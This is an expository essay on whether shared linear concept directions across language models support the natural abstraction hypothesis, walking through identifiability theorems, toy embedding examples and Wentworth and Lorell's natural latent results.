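# Shared linear concept directions in language models as evidence for natural abstractions

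## The claim, and the steps it needs

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world has certain low-dimensional summaries and that many kinds of learner will converge on them as concepts. Language models look like a good place to test it. Researchers keep finding that a concept such as tense, or the language of a sentence, varies along a straight line in a model's internal vectors, and they find similar lines in different models. The lines may be similar because those concepts are natural summaries of the world, or because the models were all trained on the same kind of text, split into tokens in the same kind of way.

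### How a language model turns text into vectors

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of text, in which nobody has labeled the superlatives or past tenses.

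Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, write such a model as a pair of functions. One function, f, takes a context x (all the text so far) and computes a list of numbers, the embedding f(x). The other, g, holds a list of the same length for each possible next token y, the unembedding g(y). Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and the sum is the token's logit, an unnormalised score. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

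p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

The usual transformer language models fit this form. It has a handy consequence. Take the ratio of two tokens' probabilities in the same context and the total cancels, which leaves

log [ p(easiest | x) / p(easy | x) ] = f(x)·(g(easiest) − g(easy)).

So the difference between two unembeddings settles how the model trades one word off against the other, in every context there is. Now suppose that the step from "easy" to "easiest" points the same way as the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". A toy model with only two dimensions is enough to see what follows. Let the context be "Of all the exams, this was the", with embedding (1.5, 1):

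| Token | Unembedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 11.4% |
| easiest | (1, 2) | 3.5 | 83.9% |
| lucky | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.6% |
| luckiest | (−1, 2) | 0.5 | 4.2% |

Both steps equal (0, 2), so "easiest" is about 7.4 times as likely as "easy", and "luckiest" is about 7.4 times as likely as "lucky", even though a sentence about exams is unlikely to mention luck. A different context changes this ratio, but it remains the same for both pairs. Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that two differences are parallel, in the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the two log ratios stay proportional across all contexts.

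The second axis of the toy model is a concept direction, a line in the vector space along which a concept varies. A linear probe is a linear function that a researcher fits to a model's internal vectors to read off a property of the input. Here the probe is trivial. If the second number is positive, the context calls for a superlative. Steering uses the same line to change the model's behaviour. Suppose the context "The exam was quite" has the embedding (1.5, −1), which makes "easy" 7.4 times as likely as "easiest". Adding (0, 2) to that embedding makes "easiest" 7.4 times as likely as "easy", while "easy" stays about 20 times as likely as "lucky". In a real model the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries and the axes are not labelled, so the researcher has to find the line from examples.

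This algebra does not depend on what the strings mean. Marconato and colleagues point out that the step between two strings of gibberish could run parallel to the step between two others, and the same symmetry in the probabilities would follow. A concept direction reflects a regularity in the model's predictions. Most of the dispute is about the separate question of where that regularity came from.

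### Temperature, and what makes an abstraction natural

The standard example of a natural abstraction is a box of gas, which Wentworth (2025) describes in *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research programme. Any observer of a real gas is somewhat uncertain about the molecules' velocities, and each collision multiplies that uncertainty. Within a short time, the observer can no longer use any detail of the starting positions and speeds to predict the gas, except for the few quantities that collisions cannot change: the total energy (equivalently, the temperature), the number of molecules and the size of the box. From then on, those quantities hold everything useful for prediction, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up with the same summary.

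The hypothesis also needs a reason why a mind or a network would store the summary in a recognisable form, since logic does not require it to. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's version of this worry, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions while their internal structures differ radically. They respond with a formal definition, the natural latent, and theorems about when one agent's hidden variables must be a function of another's. They also offer an informal argument as intuition. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another, and can carry only so much information between them, does well to carry the smallest summary that suffices. A system that must not be thrown off by any single faulty input does well to track whatever many inputs agree on. *Natural Latents* explains that the temperature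 of the gas fits both descriptions. An observer can work it out from any moderately sized portion of the gas and, once they know it, can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of another some distance away.

Some critics question even this example. Getting from molecules to temperature involves coarse-graining, which means choosing which microscopic states to group together, and they argue that this choice comes from the observer rather than the physics. If so, "natural" might only mean "natural for creatures who measure things at our scale". The objection has some force, but less against total energy, which the collisions conserve however the states are grouped.

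Other concepts are less like the gas example. A commenter under *The Plan* argued that "love" and "humor" depend on the architecture of the human mind and may be natural for humans without being natural for an AI. So the hypothesis could hold for trees and temperature but not for much of what people care about. It also doesn't imply that learners with different experience will have the same concepts at any given moment. People who have never encountered snow will probably have no concept of it, but Wentworth expects that they would immediately recognise it as a thing if they were put somewhere snowy.

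In early discussion of the hypothesis, John Maxwell distinguished a stronger and a weaker version. The *unique* abstraction hypothesis holds that there is one definitive set of abstractions for humans and AIs to converge on. The *useful* abstraction hypothesis holds that the number of workable abstractions is limited, and small enough that an AI searching widely would probably find the human ones. Navigators in different periods and cultures have used different schemes, which is a problem for the unique version. The useful version can accommodate this, provided that sea and sky determined which schemes were workable, and the navigators' tools, aims and traditions only determined which of those they used. Evidence that two models share a concept is compatible with both versions, but evidence that they differ counts much more against the unique one.

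Much of the interest in natural abstractions comes from AI safety. Wentworth's plan is roughly to understand abstraction well enough to look through an AI's internal concepts, find one that would make a good target, and point the AI's search at it. The plan fails if the AI has no such concept, or has one that resembles ours only on familiar inputs.

### Five steps from shared directions to natural abstractions

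Shared directions in language models do not support the hypothesis by themselves. The inference needs a chain:

1. Different models share concept directions.
2. What the models predict forces them to share those directions.
3. What they predict reflects the world, and not the encoding of the world in text.
4. The sharing would survive a change of data.
5. So predictors converge on natural abstractions.

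The first step is open to doubts about measurement. A probe with many parameters and few examples can find a direction for almost any property, and two teams that look for tense in two models will both tend to report finding it. A probe can also detect a property that the model never uses. It would be stronger evidence if a direction found in one model also worked in another.

The second step faces a rival explanation. Nearly all language models are transformers trained by similar methods, so the sharing might come from their common design and be evidence only about transformers. Some theorems count against this explanation by showing that models with identical next-token probabilities must share certain linear properties, regardless of how they arrived at those probabilities. But exact equality is a demanding condition. Marconato and colleagues assume two models with the same token vocabulary,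 and their result covers all models trained on the same text only if each model has the capacity to match the data distribution exactly, meaning the true probabilities of contexts and continuations. They concede that real models may fall short. One reason is that the softmax never gives any sequence a probability of zero, while many sequences never occur in real text.

Stronger theorems also make the shared geometry less informative. If identical predictions guarantee that geometry, then finding it in a second model with the same predictions adds nothing to what we could learn from the predictions themselves. The argument must then rest on an explanation of why the text has the probabilities it has, rather than on the apparent coincidence that two models have similar geometry.

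The third step addresses this, and it faces three objections. The first concerns tokenization. If the software that cuts up text splits "luckiest" into "luck" and "iest", some of the regularity a model learns is about spelling. The second concerns text statistics. Superlatives tend to follow "the" and precede phrases like "in the world", so a program that only counted which words appear near each other might find similar directions. The third concerns human convention. The suffix "-est" is a habit of English speakers, whereas exams differ in difficulty whatever anyone writes about them. A direction for the language of a text is harder to classify, since it tracks something real that is itself a human convention. Marconato and colleagues say that where linear properties involve meaningful strings, the symmetries in the probabilities likely reflect regularities in human-produced text. This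 is compatible with both views, because how people write depends partly on how the world is.

One could grant all of that without accepting the fourth step. Even if text represents the world faithfully, a result about every model of one data distribution doesn't establish what models of another would learn. Two networks trained on the same web pages may agree because they share that data, so their agreement is weak evidence about a network trained on different data. The hypothesis concerns a wide variety of learners, so supporting it requires finding the concept again in models trained on text from elsewhere, or on data other than text.

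The conclusion also requires that a direction summarize what separate parts of the world have in common, as temperature does for a gas. A direction could pass every earlier test without doing this. Stability is good evidence that it does, but does not guarantee it. The unique version of the hypothesis also requires showing that no quite different set of concepts would have served the predictor equally well.

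### Where the participants stand

Wentworth and Lorell think that convergence already happens in practice, and "to at least a large extent" by default. They argue that humans converge because babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and so must have worked out most of the candidate meanings beforehand. They cite the large amount of human-interpretable structure found in neural networks as evidence of convergence between humans and AI. For convergence between AI systems, they cite the success of merging models and a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that different networks are coming to represent data in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell say the field lacks a guarantee of convergence, which they try to provide with their theorems.

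These observations are uneven evidence for the full chain. Babies share a brain design as well as a world, so their shared concepts could come from either. The cited merging work combines fine-tuned language models, and people usually merge models that descend from the same original, whose vectors agreed before fine-tuning began. Finding human concepts in a model trained on human writing helps anyone who wants to understand the model, but those concepts could have come from the writing. An earlier post, *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, makes the more modest claim that interpretability methods (techniques for working out what a network's internals represent), though still primitive, suggest that the networks' concepts are "not totally alien". That seems to be about as much as such observations can support.

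Wentworth is much more skeptical of this kind of evidence than his paper's introduction might suggest. On the web forum LessWrong, in *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, Blee-Goldman asked him whether a 2025 machine-learning paper, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, supported the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, replied that his default assumption about empirical machine-learning papers is that the authors "Are Not Measuring What They Think They Are Measuring". He allowed that the paper technically raised the probability of the hypothesis, but said the right way to think about it was "it's probably irrelevant". Blee-Goldman then asked whether a test that controlled for confounders, such as one with English and some other language, would change his mind.

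A harsher remark appeared under the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents*. A reader had asked how the theory would lead to applications in AI safety. The reply was that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused about natural abstractions and also language", and about agency and intelligence. The writer describes "the path we're optimizing for", which is to get the core theory of agency right first, and refers the reader to *The Plan*. The reply therefore comes from one of the paper's two authors, almost certainly Wentworth.

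That reply deserves limited weight, because the writer calls it an opinion and gives no argument for it. It concerns applying the theory to language models, not whether networks resemble one another, so it does not contradict the paper's introduction. *The Plan* suggests that Wentworth would prefer a test that trains networks of several architectures on several datasets from real physical systems, ideally images or video, and looks for convergence in what the networks represent and how. Comparing language models trained on overlapping collections of text is far from that test. Still, the remark is awkward for anyone who cites shared directions in favour of the hypothesis, since the hypothesis's leading proponent has not asked for that support.

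Other readers have made the opposite complaint, that Wentworth's work stays at the level of random variables and causal diagrams. They would like it to identify the abstractions that an actual language model uses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, expects some overlap between an AI's concepts and human ones but doubts they would match closely enough to rely on. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 post, Wentworth traces most of the known differences between their views to this question and gives Yudkowsky's side a probability of perhaps 10 to 20%. Marconato and colleagues take no side. Their analysis assumes nothing about the process that generates language and posits no hidden variables behind it. This is part of why their proofs are so general, and also why the proofs cannot establish the third step without another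 kind of evidence.

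## Proofs about models that predict identically

Two separately trained language models can give every next token the same probability in every context and still differ internally in many ways. A theorem shows that, under a condition that looks mild, the last-layer vectors of two such models must be the same up to a single linear transformation, and so must certain concept directions. This is the strongest support for the chain's second step, that what models predict forces them to share directions.

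### When predictions fix the vectors

Statisticians traditionally call a model identifiable when its predictions determine its parameters exactly. Neural networks are never identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, therefore asked only whether the predictions determine the functions f and g, up to some simple class of transformations.

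Their theorem covers any model in which p(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Besides GPT-2 and GPT-3, this includes BERT (which fills in blanked-out words), ordinary image classifiers, and systems that learn to pick the right patch of an image from a set of distractors. The function f can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the last operation is a dot product. Models that add a separate bias to each token's logit also fit, because one can append a 1 to every embedding and store the bias as the matching entry of the unembedding.

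Two models can make identical predictions with different embeddings and unembeddings. Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes all the logits in a context by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Only differences between unembeddings affect the predictions, so it helps to choose a reference token y₀ and write g₀(y) for g(y) − g(y₀). Applying an invertible matrix to all the embeddings and a compensating one to the unembeddings also leaves the predictions unchanged, because every dot product stays the same. An invertible matrix turns, stretches or slants a space without flattening it, so another matrix can undo the change.

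According to the theorem, the representations of models that predict identically can differ in no other way if the diversity condition holds. The condition requires the embeddings, taken over all contexts, to span the whole d-dimensional space, and the differences g₀(y) to span it as well. That takes at least d + 1 tokens, so a model with a few thousand dimensions and a vocabulary of tens of thousands has more than enough. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because randomly initialised unembeddings satisfy it with probability one. That is reasonable, but a model can satisfy the condition and still barely use some direction, in which case its predictions barely constrain what lies along that direction.

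### From equal probabilities to one matrix

Let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be distribution-equivalent models with vectors of the same dimension d, and let (f, g) satisfy the diversity condition. The proof uses only school algebra and a few basic facts about matrices.

1. In any context x, the ratio p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) is the same for both models. The softmax total cancels from each ratio, leaving exp(f(x)·g₀(y)) for one model and exp(f′(x)·g′₀(y)) for the other.
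2. Taking logarithms gives f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g′₀(y), for every context and every token.
3. By the diversity condition, there are d tokens whose differences g₀(y) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Make these the columns of a matrix G, and make the other model's differences for the same tokens the columns of G′. The d equations then collapse into one: Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x), where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.
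4. G is invertible, so f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G′ᵀ. Only unembeddings enter into A, so the same matrix works for every context.
5. The embeddings f(x) span all d dimensions. A matrix that flattened the space could not produce them, so A is invertible.
6. Substituting f = Af′ back into the equality of dot products gives g′₀(y) = Aᵀg₀(y).

Roeder and colleagues assumed diversity in both models. Marconato and colleagues, whose version this is, need it in only one.

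In the third step, Gᵀf(x) is a list of d log-ratios, which record how probable the model makes each of d chosen tokens relative to the reference token. The embedding is this list multiplied by a matrix. Two distribution-equivalent models have the same list, so they have the same embeddings up to A, regardless of how they were built or trained. For example, a recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) would have the same embeddings as a transformer, up to A, if its vectors had the same dimension and it made the same predictions.

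### Four tokens in two dimensions

Give "easy" the unembedding (0, 0), "easiest" (1, 0), "lucky" (0, 1) and "luckiest" (1, 1). If the embedding of a context is (f₁, f₂), the four logits are 0, f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂. The two log-ratios are then

log [ p(easiest) / p(easy) ] = f₁ − 0 = f₁

log [ p(luckiest) / p(lucky) ] = (f₁ + f₂) − f₂ = f₁.

Both equal the first coordinate of the embedding in every context. The table compares this "upright" model with two others that give the same probabilities. The "turned" one is the toy model introduced earlier, with the same context, "Of all the exams, this was the".

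| | Upright | Turned | Slanted | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the context | (2, −3) | (1.5, 1) | (2.5, −3) | |
| easy | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 11.4% |
| easiest | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 83.9% |
| lucky | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6% |
| luckiest | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 2) | 4.2% |

For the slanted model, A has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and multiplying it by (2.5, −3) gives (2, −3). In that model, the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest" are both (2, 1). They would be equal for any choice of A, because they are the same vector in the upright model and multiplying equal vectors by Aᵀ gives equal results.

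Angles and lengths differ between the two models. The superlative direction is at right angles to the direction from "easy" to "lucky" in the upright model, but the angle is about 63 degrees in the slanted model, and the lengths are different too. So if the directions for two different concepts are perpendicular or have a certain cosine similarity in one model, the same need not be true in another model that makes identical predictions.

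A lack of parallelism also carries over between the models. If we move "luckiest" to (1, 2) in the upright model, the log-ratio of "luckiest" to "lucky" becomes f₁ + f₂, which is −1 in the exam context. "Luckiest" is then less likely than "lucky" in that context, although "easiest" is still far more likely than "easy". The step from "easy" to "easiest" is (1, 0) and the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" is (1, 1). These point in different directions, and no invertible matrix can make them parallel.

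Marconato and colleagues warn against confusing linear properties, which concern how one model arranges its inputs, with linear equivalence, which relates two models to each other. Researchers have also found tokens arranged in circles. An invertible matrix turns a circle into an ellipse or another circle, so under the diversity condition, every distribution-equivalent model of the same width would also arrange those tokens in a closed loop. The theorem therefore applies to loops as well as lines, and it does not explain why a model would represent a concept as a line.

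### A coordinate that no unembedding uses

We can add a third entry to the upright model's embeddings that is 1 if the context contains a comma and 0 otherwise, and give every unembedding a 0 in that position. This leaves the logits unchanged. A linear probe can detect the comma with perfect accuracy, but steering along that axis doesn't change the next-word prediction. Another model with the same predictions could scramble the entry or leave it out.

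The diversity condition rules this out because the unembedding differences no longer span the space. Marconato and colleagues give a subtler counterexample, with three tokens whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate is nonzero but equal for all three tokens, so its contribution cancels in the softmax. When they add a rapid cosine wave to that coordinate of the embeddings, a straight row of points becomes wavy but no probability changes.

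Real models keep a lot of information that a probe could find. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models map different texts to different internal vectors. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from a model's hidden activations. The activations therefore retain the comma, along with everything else about the text. This doesn't imply that the comma sits in an idle coordinate, because if the diversity condition holds, any difference between two embeddings changes some probability, though perhaps by a tiny amount.

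Marconato and colleagues handle idle coordinates by projecting the span of the embeddings and the span of the unembedding differences onto each other. The two projections always have the same dimension, which they call the model's effective complexity. Anything outside the projections does not affect the dot product. The model with the comma has three-dimensional embeddings but an effective complexity of two.

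In Theorem 5, they prove that two models give the same next-token distribution if and only if the models have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps connect the parts of their embeddings and unembeddings that affect the predictions. The map for the unembeddings must compensate for the map for the embeddings. They call this relation extended linear equivalence. It requires neither the diversity condition nor vectors with the same number of entries, so it holds between the two-entry and three-entry toy models.

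The extension to different lengths is narrow, because models of different widths can predict identically only if the wider one leaves some of its space unused. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has vectors of 768 entries, and the larger versions have longer ones. If two of these versions each satisfied the diversity condition, their effective complexities would differ, so by Theorem 5 their predictions would have to differ somewhere.

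Parallel steps also stay parallel under extended equivalence, but only outside the idle part. This follows from their Lemma 8, the link already described between parallel differences and proportional log-ratios. Suppose one log-ratio is always β times another, for some fixed, nonzero β. (In the four-token example β is 1; it would be 2 if the first step were twice as long as the second.) Then the first unembedding difference minus β times the second has a dot product of zero with every embedding. It must therefore lie in the idle part, so the two differences are parallel outside it. The condition on log-ratios depends only on probabilities, so it holds in all distribution-equivalent models or in none of them.

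### Concepts as questions

Parallel unembeddings are about the word that comes next. Many of the concepts that people probe for, such as the language of a passage, are about what someone has already written. Marconato and colleagues bring these into the theory by treating a concept as a question. Take a context s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", append a query q, such as "What is the written language?", and see which replies the model considers likely. The model has relational linearity for this query if a single matrix Q and a single vector b convert the embedding before the question into the embedding after it:

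f(s followed by q) = Q f(s) + b, for every context s.

The equation has to hold only in the directions that distinguish the relevant replies, for instance "English" from "Italian". This is still demanding, because the network computes the left-hand side by processing the longer text from the start, and in general there is no reason for the result to be a linear function of the earlier embedding.

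Where the property does hold, it implies that a linear probe exists. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" after a question are a weighted sum of the entries of f(s), plus a constant, so a probe on f(s) can give the model's answer before the question is asked, though that answer may be wrong about the text. Steering also follows if the query depends on some direction that the other queries don't depend on, because adding a vector along that direction changes the reply to that query without changing the others.

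Suppose that in the upright model the log-odds of "yes" to some question are 3f₁ − 1, which is 5 in the exam context. In the slanted model, the probe for the same log-odds is 6f′₁ + 3f′₂ − 1, which also gives 15 − 9 − 1 = 5. Aᵀ converts the old weights (3, 0) into the new weights (6, 3).

Theorem 14 is the general version and gives *All or None* its title. If one model has relational linearity for a query, so does every distribution-equivalent model, provided two requirements are met. The directions that distinguish the replies must lie in the part of the unembedding space that affects predictions, and the directions of f(s) that the query depends on must lie in the part of the embedding space that affects predictions. The diversity condition guarantees both.

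The comma shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose the three-entry model's vocabulary also includes "yes" and "no", and its log-odds of "yes" to "Was there a comma?" are ten times the third entry, minus five. An equivalent model gives the same answers because it processes the same text. But if its embedding of s omits the comma, no probe on that embedding can predict the answer. Only the first model then has the property, even though the two models agree on every probability.

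Relational linearity can also be stated in terms of probabilities alone. Under the diversity condition, f(s) is a re-encoded list of next-token log-ratios. The property therefore means that the log-odds between two replies to the question are a fixed weighted sum of the log-odds between possible next words before the question is added, plus a constant. This is plausible for the language of a passage, since an Italian text will probably continue with an Italian word. It is much less plausible for the presence of a comma six words back. The theorem is therefore most useful for concepts that affect the very next word, and much less useful for information that the model has encoded but that does not yet affect its predictions.

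### Consistency and correctness

Parallel steps can connect strings of gibberish, and relational linearity doesn't depend on meaning either. Marconato and colleagues mention the query "Whatever follows reply with 42", which should get the same reply after any context. A model that always gave that reply would satisfy the definition of relational linearity with a matrix of zeros. The theorem separates properties that all equivalent models share from those they need not share, and many artificial properties are among the shared ones.

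*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Representations are statistically identifiable if they come out the same on every training run, up to a simple transformation. They are structurally identifiable if they also match some hidden variable in the process that generated the data. Roeder's theorem and its extension establish only the statistical kind, while the natural abstraction hypothesis needs something closer to the structural kind. Roeder and colleagues warned of a social version of this problem, in which training could lock in biased representations for a particular dataset and task, and learned representations can lend such biases a "false veneer of certified objectivity".

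Structural results do exist, but they depend on assumptions about how the data was generated. Roeder's proof descends from work on nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden sources from their mixtures, and some theorems in that field prove that the true variables can be recovered. *I Predict Therefore I Am* assumes that discrete hidden concepts generate the tokens, and shows that a language model's representations then approximate the logarithms of those concepts' probabilities given the context, up to an invertible linear map. If real text arose in that way, concept directions would track real hidden variables. But a large part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a definite set of such variables exists, so a theorem that assumes this is not evidence for it.

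### The last layer and the layers before it

The results so far concern f(x), the vector that enters the final dot product. The proof does not apply to middle layers, because further nonlinear layers separate them from the logits. Most reported concept directions lie in middle layers, however, and the empirical work on relational linearity that Marconato and colleagues build on also looked at hidden layers.

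Suppose a middle layer of one network stores two numbers, (h₁, h₂). Another network stores (h₁, h₂ + h₁²) at the same point, and its next layer subtracts h₁². The two networks make identical predictions, but points that form a straight line in one can lie on a parabola in the other. A transformer might be unable to do this neatly, and training might never lead to it, but the theorem does not exclude it. Roeder and colleagues say that earlier layers are not necessarily identifiable, and when they compared four GPT-2 models, they found the last layers much more linearly correlated than the earlier ones.

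Nelson and colleagues extend the guarantee to middle layers by assuming that the rest of the network stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. In two models with the same identifiable outputs, the middle-layer vectors then agree up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This limit is zero when there is no distortion, but it rises steeply, to 0.14 times the constant for 1% distortion and 0.46 times for 10%.

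They acknowledge that this condition is difficult to test but point out that several popular training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. They could control the distortion directly in small autoencoders trained to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, and separately trained pairs agreed more closely as the distortion fell. In a language model, a small L seems unlikely for a layer far from the output, because the network presumably has to ignore many differences between contexts and magnify a few others to predict the next word.

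Transformer design may be another reason to expect linear features in the middle layers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that the parts of a transformer communicate through linear interfaces. For example, when an attention head moves information between token positions, it multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix. The paper argues that any meaningful feature the network reads out this way must lie in a linear subspace that stays the same across contexts. That would help explain why linear probes work so well in the middle of the network, but it would not show that two models have the same features there. It would also make the linear format a consequence of transformer design, which other learners need not share. This isn't a serious problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns the summaries that learners converge on and not the format in which they store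 them. But it makes finding linear features in a second transformer less surprising than it might appear.

### Parallels that the theorem does not predict

Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers reliably find shared geometry that identical predictions alone don't guarantee. Their theory guarantees parallels only within the part of the space that affects predictions, yet published plots repeatedly show parallels among the full vectors. These plots usually come from principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Large distortions in the rest of the space would dominate those directions and hide the parallels. Since the parallels are visible, the distortions in trained models are apparently small, though Theorem 5 doesn't require them to be.

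They suggest two explanations. Developers may happen to choose a vector length at which the diversity condition holds, leaving no idle part to distort, or the training algorithm or architecture may favour a tidy subset of the equivalent models. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* develops a version of the second idea by analysing what next-token training preserves when a model must pass its information through a low-dimensional bottleneck. In the simplest setting, a direction's priority depends on how common it is in the data multiplied by how useful it is for prediction. In synthetic tasks, trained transformers and pretrained language models, the directions that the theory singled out became the most linearly readable.

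This account only partly fits the natural abstractions hypothesis. The hypothesis would lead one to expect roughly that a concept's prominence depends on how useful it is for prediction. But prominence also depends on how common the concept is, which varies with the collection of text. A concept that is prominent in a model of web pages could be faint in a model of legal contracts, even if it is equally useful in both whenever it comes up.

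### How exact the agreement has to be

Theorem 5 applies to trained models only if they reach the same distribution. Marconato and colleagues concede that capacity is limited, but they set aside the possibility that training gets stuck short of the optimum. Even a perfect fit would cover only the contexts that occur in the data. Roeder and colleagues derive their equations for contexts and tokens with positive probability in the data distribution, so the matrix A connects the two models' embeddings of those contexts. The models could disagree on text unlike anything in the training data, and then the theorem would not apply.

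Rare tokens are a problem even within the data, because the proof uses log-ratios, which are very sensitive to small probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a hundred million, the two models differ on hardly any prediction of practical interest, but their log-ratios between that token and a common one differ by about 4.6. That is more than twice the shift of 2 that separates "easiest" from "easy" in the toy example.

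Nelson and colleagues measured how closely the last layers match in two copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, trained separately with the same design and data. Reordering the entries of one model's vectors to match the other's left an average error of about 22% of the diameter of the space, and the best linear map reduced it to about 13%. They describe the linear alignment of such models as excellent, which seems generous because typical distances in a space are smaller than its diameter. A theorem that assumes identical predictions cannot account for the remaining mismatch, and a small gap in predictions does not guarantee a small gap in embeddings. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with highly dissimilar representations but a small KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution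 is from another.

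## Proofs about hidden variables: when a direction is a natural latent

Even if two models share a direction for the language of a text, as the theorems about identical predictions imply, this doesn't show that language summarises anything that separate parts of the world have in common. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latent theorems address this question for hidden variables rather than vectors.

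### Alice and Bob

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned to predict X₁ and X₂, which could be two distant regions of a gas or two passages of a document. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values, and they agree on where X₁ stops and X₂ starts. But each explains the predictions with their own hidden variables, which could be completely different from the other's.

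A natural latent is a hidden variable that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. A hidden variable satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know it. The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, since someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. A hidden variable satisfies redundancy if we can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In a photograph of a bicycle, the colour of the frame is redundant because we can work it out from any small patch of the frame.

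Real variables rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so we measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mediation error is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once we know the hidden variable. The redundancy error is the uncertainty left about the hidden variable when we have seen only one of X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell write these errors as KL divergences, while *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives an equivalent version using mutual information, which is easier to calculate with.

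The central theorem is that any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. Call the mediator M and the redundant variable R.

1. An observer who sees only X₁ can compute R, and so can an observer who sees only X₂.
2. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two observers' copies of R are independent too.
3. But the two copies are always equal. Two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if no uncertainty is left in either.
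4. So anyone who knows M knows R.

In the approximate version, the errors add up along the way, and M leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about R.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same X₁ and X₂ determine each other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled.

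Now suppose Alice knows that Bob's hidden variable mediates, and knows nothing else about it. If hers is a natural latent, then it is redundant, so it is a function of Bob's whatever he chose. For the converse, Bob might have made the laziest possible choice and used X₁ itself as his hidden variable, which mediates trivially. Or he might have used X₂. To be safe, Alice needs a variable that is a function of each, and that is just what redundancy means. So a variable of Alice's that mediates is certain to be a function of Bob's exactly when it is a natural latent. (Without the requirement that Alice's variable mediates, she could pick a constant, which is a function of anything and tells her nothing.)

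This is close to what the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, but the guarantee applies to Bob only if his hidden variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. It also establishes only that a function exists, and that function could be very complicated, so Bob need not store Alice's variable along a line, or even separately from his other variables.

A natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires some function of X₁ to equal some function of X₂ with certainty, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given the shared value. A language model's own predictions can meet these conditions only in trivial cases. The softmax gives every continuation a positive probability, so no varying feature of the context matches a feature of the next token with certainty. Any natural latent we find in these predictions will therefore be approximate.

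### How close is close enough?

Wentworth and Lorell use a coin to calculate how much the theorem's guarantee weakens when its conditions hold only approximately. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes each batch's median, which just records whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because they are independent once the bias is known. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same one. Carol can estimate the bias from one batch to within about 0.03 either way, so the other batch's median is in real doubt only for the 6% or so of possible biases closest to ½. The exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

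The true figure is about 0.04 bits. The bound is loose partly because the formula counts the redundancy error twice, although Carol computes the first median exactly from the first batch. Counting the error once lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

The bias itself is a less clear case. Wentworth and Lorell offer the bias of a die as an intuitive example of an approximate natural latent, with the rolls split into two batches of 500. But for Carol's coin, a second batch narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of about √2, which gives half a bit of information however large the batches are. Half a bit is small only relative to the information the batches share, which is a little under four bits at 1,000 flips and grows slowly with more. So calling a latent "approximately natural" requires a scale, and the theory does not set a threshold.

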